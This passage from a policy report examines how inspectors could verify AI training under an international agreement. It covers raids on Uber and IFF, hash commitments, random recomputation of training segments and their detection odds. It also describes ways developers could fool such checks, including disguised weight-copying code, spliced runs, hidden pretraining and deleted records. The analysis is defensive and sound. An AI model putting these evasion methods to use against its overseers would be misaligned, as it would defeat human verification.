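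Inspectors could not record all the traffic between machines. Baker and colleagues estimate that a device tapping one connection would fill a one-terabyte drive every 0.1 to 10 seconds. The device would have to keep random samples or analyse the traffic as it passed. A developer could also disguise prohibited model weights as harmless output.

### Surprise raids on companies

Regulators already raid companies without notice, and some companies have responded by locking or deleting their files. In April 2015 Dutch authorities raided Uber's Amsterdam office. Twenty minutes later an executive assistant's laptop shut down. Travis Kalanick, Uber's chief executive in San Francisco, had ordered staff to cut the Amsterdam computers off from the company's network, according to *'Hit the kill switch'* (Stare Into The Lights My Pretties, 2022), a repost of a Washington Post article based on leaked Uber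 records. *Uber Files* (International Consortium of Investigative Journalists, 2022) reports that Uber used this "kill switch" during raids in at least six countries.

According to a Post article reprinted in the Sun Journal, Uber used ordinary network-management software to cut laptops off from its files even after the authorities had seized them. The evidence was on servers elsewhere, and an inspector could have watched every employee in the office without seeing anyone hide anything.

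Uber locked the files rather than erasing them, so the authorities still had a chance of getting them. The Post could not establish whether the authorities eventually obtained everything they wanted, but it noted an earlier Bloomberg report that in at least one case Uber later handed over records that had been unavailable during the raid. Inspectors would have much less leverage over a government that locked its own servers than a court has over a company that wants to keep doing business in the country.

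In March 2023 the European Commission, which enforces EU competition law, inspected several fragrance companies at the same time and without warning, according to Cuatrecasas' *European Commission fines IF&F for obstructing inspection* (2024). At International Flavors & Fragrances (IFF), inspectors reviewed some employees' phones and found that a senior employee had deleted WhatsApp messages exchanged with a competitor. On 24 June 2024 the Commission fined the company €15.9 million, as it announced in *Commission fines International Flavors & Fragrances €15.9 million for deleting WhatsApp messages* (2024).

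Malay Mail (2024) reported that IFF immediately admitted what had happened and helped the Commission recover the messages. Inspectors could not have recovered the papers Iraqis burned in 1997. A message between two companies also exists on at least two phones, so inspecting both companies at the same time gives inspectors a second chance to find it.

The European Commission fined IFF over deleted messages while the cartel investigation was still open, and it did not first have to prove that the messages revealed a cartel. The Commission's *Questions and answers on the Commission's decision to fine IFF* (2024) explains that companies must cooperate actively and make all relevant information available. According to the law firm Steptoe, the Commission had already fined companies for misconduct during raids, but this was the first case that centred on deleted messages.

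Sealing a server room would not have prevented what Uber did. The IAEA puts numbered, tamper-evident seals on nuclear material, and Wasil and colleagues treat them as a precedent for inspecting AI hardware. Such a seal on a server room can show that someone opened the door, but not that someone on another continent deleted the files inside.

### Securing evidence before the inspection

Inspectors who cannot reach files before the owner deletes them need evidence that is already outside the owner's control. An agreement could begin by specifying which records developers must keep and for how long, so that a missing log would itself be a violation. But this requirement alone cannot prevent deletion, and a government hiding a prohibited project might rather be accused of deleting records than of running the project.

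It would be safer for the developer to send copies of its logs to an independent body as its machines produce them. Baker and colleagues describe chips that issue signed records of their work and keep a tamper-proof count of how many they have issued. If a chip had issued 500 records and the owner produced 499, inspectors would know one was missing. The chips could also lose some of their functions unless they regularly received confirmation that the records had arrived, so a developer that withheld records would lose computing power.

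Governments and companies may refuse to give outsiders detailed logs. They could instead give inspectors a hash commitment, a short code, often 32 bytes long, that a hash function computes from a record of any length. Changing a single character in the record produces a different code, and nobody knows a practical way to construct another record that matches the original code. Inspectors cannot reconstruct the record from the code. When the government or company later hands over the record, the inspectors compute its code and compare it with the one they already hold.

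A developer can cover millions of records with a single code. It computes a code for each record, then a new code from each pair of codes, and repeats the pairing until one code remains. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) applied this structure, called a hash tree, to AI training and had the developer sign the final code. To prove that a record belongs to the set, the developer supplies the record and the code it was combined with at each level. A million records require 20 such codes, or 640 bytes.

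If the developer then erases a record, the inspectors still have proof that it existed, though they cannot recover its contents. The date of the commitment also limits when someone could have invented a false record. UNSCOM had no such check on Iraq's account of the secret destruction of 1991.

### Recomputing random parts of the training

A commitment shows that a training log has not changed, but the developer may have invented the log in the first place. Inspectors can test this by repeating some of the training:

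1. The developer divides the run into segments and saves the weights at the start and end of each.
2. It lodges a hash commitment to all the segments.
3. The inspectors then choose segments at random.
4. For each one, they load the starting weights, train on the declared data and compare their result with the declared end weights.

AI chips do not always produce exactly the same result when they repeat a calculation, so small differences are normal and inspectors have to set a tolerance for them. Repeating a whole run would take as much computing as the original, and *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023) notes that even re-running segments takes so much that inspectors could re-run only a few.

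A few can be enough. The calculation is the same as for finding dummy servers. If 1 per cent of the segments are false, 300 random checks find at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 per cent:

| Share of false segments | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 per cent | 63% | 95% | More than 99.9% |
| 0.1 per cent | 10% | 26% | 63% |

The number of checks needed hardly depends on the length of the run. If a run has a million segments, 300 checks repeat only 0.03 per cent of it.

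Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues (2026), in *SciCheck*, tested this approach on small models, including one that told cats from dogs. They invented part of some training runs and checked ten segments of each. When 10 per cent of a run was invented, their system missed between 31 and 47 per cent of these runs, depending on the type of model, while the calculation predicts up to 35 per cent. When half the run was invented, the system missed none. Tests that used only the developer's reported statistics did little better than chance, because the invented runs used statistics copied from real training.

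A developer that knew which segments the inspectors would check could do those honestly and invent the rest. Nguyen and colleagues therefore suggest choosing segments with random numbers generated only after the developer has lodged its commitment. They found a weakness in choosing segments in stages during a run. If the developer knows there will be ten checks and has already seen all ten, it can safely invent everything that follows. Inspectors should therefore reveal no choices until the developer has lodged its commitment for the whole run.

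*Training Witnesses* (Liu and Sharma, 2026) describes software that checks a training run while it is happening. The software adds a signed entry to a record after every training step and replays about 1 per cent of the steps. By the same calculation, a developer that falsified 300 steps would have about a 5 per cent chance of having none of them replayed. Liu and Sharma tested the software on models with 100 million to two billion weights. In their main tests, training took at most 19 per cent longer and used at most 11 per cent more memory. The software almost always detected changes to the training data large enough to corrupt a model.

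### What these checks can miss

A developer can commit to a false record as easily as to a true one, and can leave a whole project out of the commitment. Random recomputation detects some false records, but a clever cheat can design one that passes.

Baker and colleagues describe a developer that submits "training" code which copies finished weights out of a file disguised as data. Inspectors who re-ran it would get the declared result. They would have to examine the code as well as its output, and the developer could try to disguise the code too. The developer could also join parts of two different runs. If there is one false join among 100,000 segments, 300 random checks have only a 0.3 per cent chance of finding it. A test that takes little compute, such as looking for sudden jumps in the weights, works better because inspectors can run it on every segment.

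Another trick is to do most of the training in secret and declare only the end of it. The declared part would be genuine, so any segment the inspectors re-ran would pass. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* recommends checking that the starting weights look random, as they should if a run began from scratch. But developers often have good reasons to start from an existing model, and inspectors would then need that model's history too.

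These checks cover only the computers that inspectors know about. A developer could give inspectors a perfect record of one data centre while training a prohibited model in another, so the value of the training records depends on how complete the chip register is.

Choosing where to do the recomputation is also difficult, because neither the United States nor China would want to send its best model to a rival's laboratory. Scher and Thiergart propose a data centre that all parties trust not to leak the material, but they acknowledge that it would be hard to build.

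### Missing files with innocent explanations

Developers routinely delete records. A thousand checkpoints of the trillion-weight model would take up 1,000 TB, so a company has good reason to delete old ones. Even the system that Nguyen and colleagues designed has the developer erase the other checkpoints after inspectors have chosen their segments. This reduces the storage needed by a factor of 5 to 17.

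An inspector who didn't know this might find most of the run's records missing and suspect a cover-up. UNSCOM had the same difficulty with the purged computers it found in Iraq. Agreed retention rules would help, particularly if the developer also had to log each deletion.

Suppose an honest developer loses one segment in a thousand through disk failures and mistakes. If inspectors made 300 random checks and treated any missing segment as proof of cheating, they would wrongly accuse about 26 per cent of such developers. But if they tolerated losses at that rate, a cheat could delete the same number of incriminating segments. The pattern of missing segments might help to distinguish accidents from cheating, since accidental losses should be scattered, whereas a cheat would probably delete everything from a particular week or project.

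Recomputation can also produce false alarms. The system that Nguyen and colleagues tested rejected 4.4 per cent of honest runs for one type of model and none for the other two. A failed check should therefore lead to more checks and questions before anyone makes an accusation.

### How ready the methods were in 2026

Hash commitments are simple and well understood, and developers could start lodging them now. Recomputation is much less ready for use. Nguyen and colleagues tested models with at most 500,000 weights and did not build the public ledger that would hold the commitments. The largest model Liu and Sharma tested was 500 times smaller than the trillion-weight example.

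Both systems are mainly meant to make scientific claims more trustworthy, and neither has faced a determined government. The practical version of Liu and Sharma's system runs on the developer's own machines and assumes that the developer cannot imitate or alter the deliberately obscured program that signs the record. That assumption may be reasonable for a university laboratory, but a state could assign a large team of engineers to break the program.

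Zero-knowledge proofs could eventually remove the need for random checks. These mathematical proofs let anyone verify that a calculation was correct without seeing the private data behind it. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) describes systems that prove each training step used the committed data and weights. Speed is the main obstacle. Liu and Sharma cite a system that takes just under a second per step for a model with ten million weights. If the time grew in proportion to model size, each step for a model with a trillion weights would take about 28 hours.

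Rules on how people use finished models face similar problems. In *Beyond Training*, Ansari (2026) rated 20 ways of monitoring and controlling such use. Companies already used the basic technology for 15 of them commercially, but he judged none adequate against a highly capable state running the model itself. The ratings are mostly one researcher's, although a second person checked seven and broadly agreed.

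Baker and colleagues expected that states could evade the technical methods until researchers made substantial progress. They considered whistleblower programmes closer to ready, because these need no new technology. An engineer who helped run a secret training job will still remember it after someone deletes the logs. Whether inspectors hear about it depends on how many people knew and how loyal or frightened they are.
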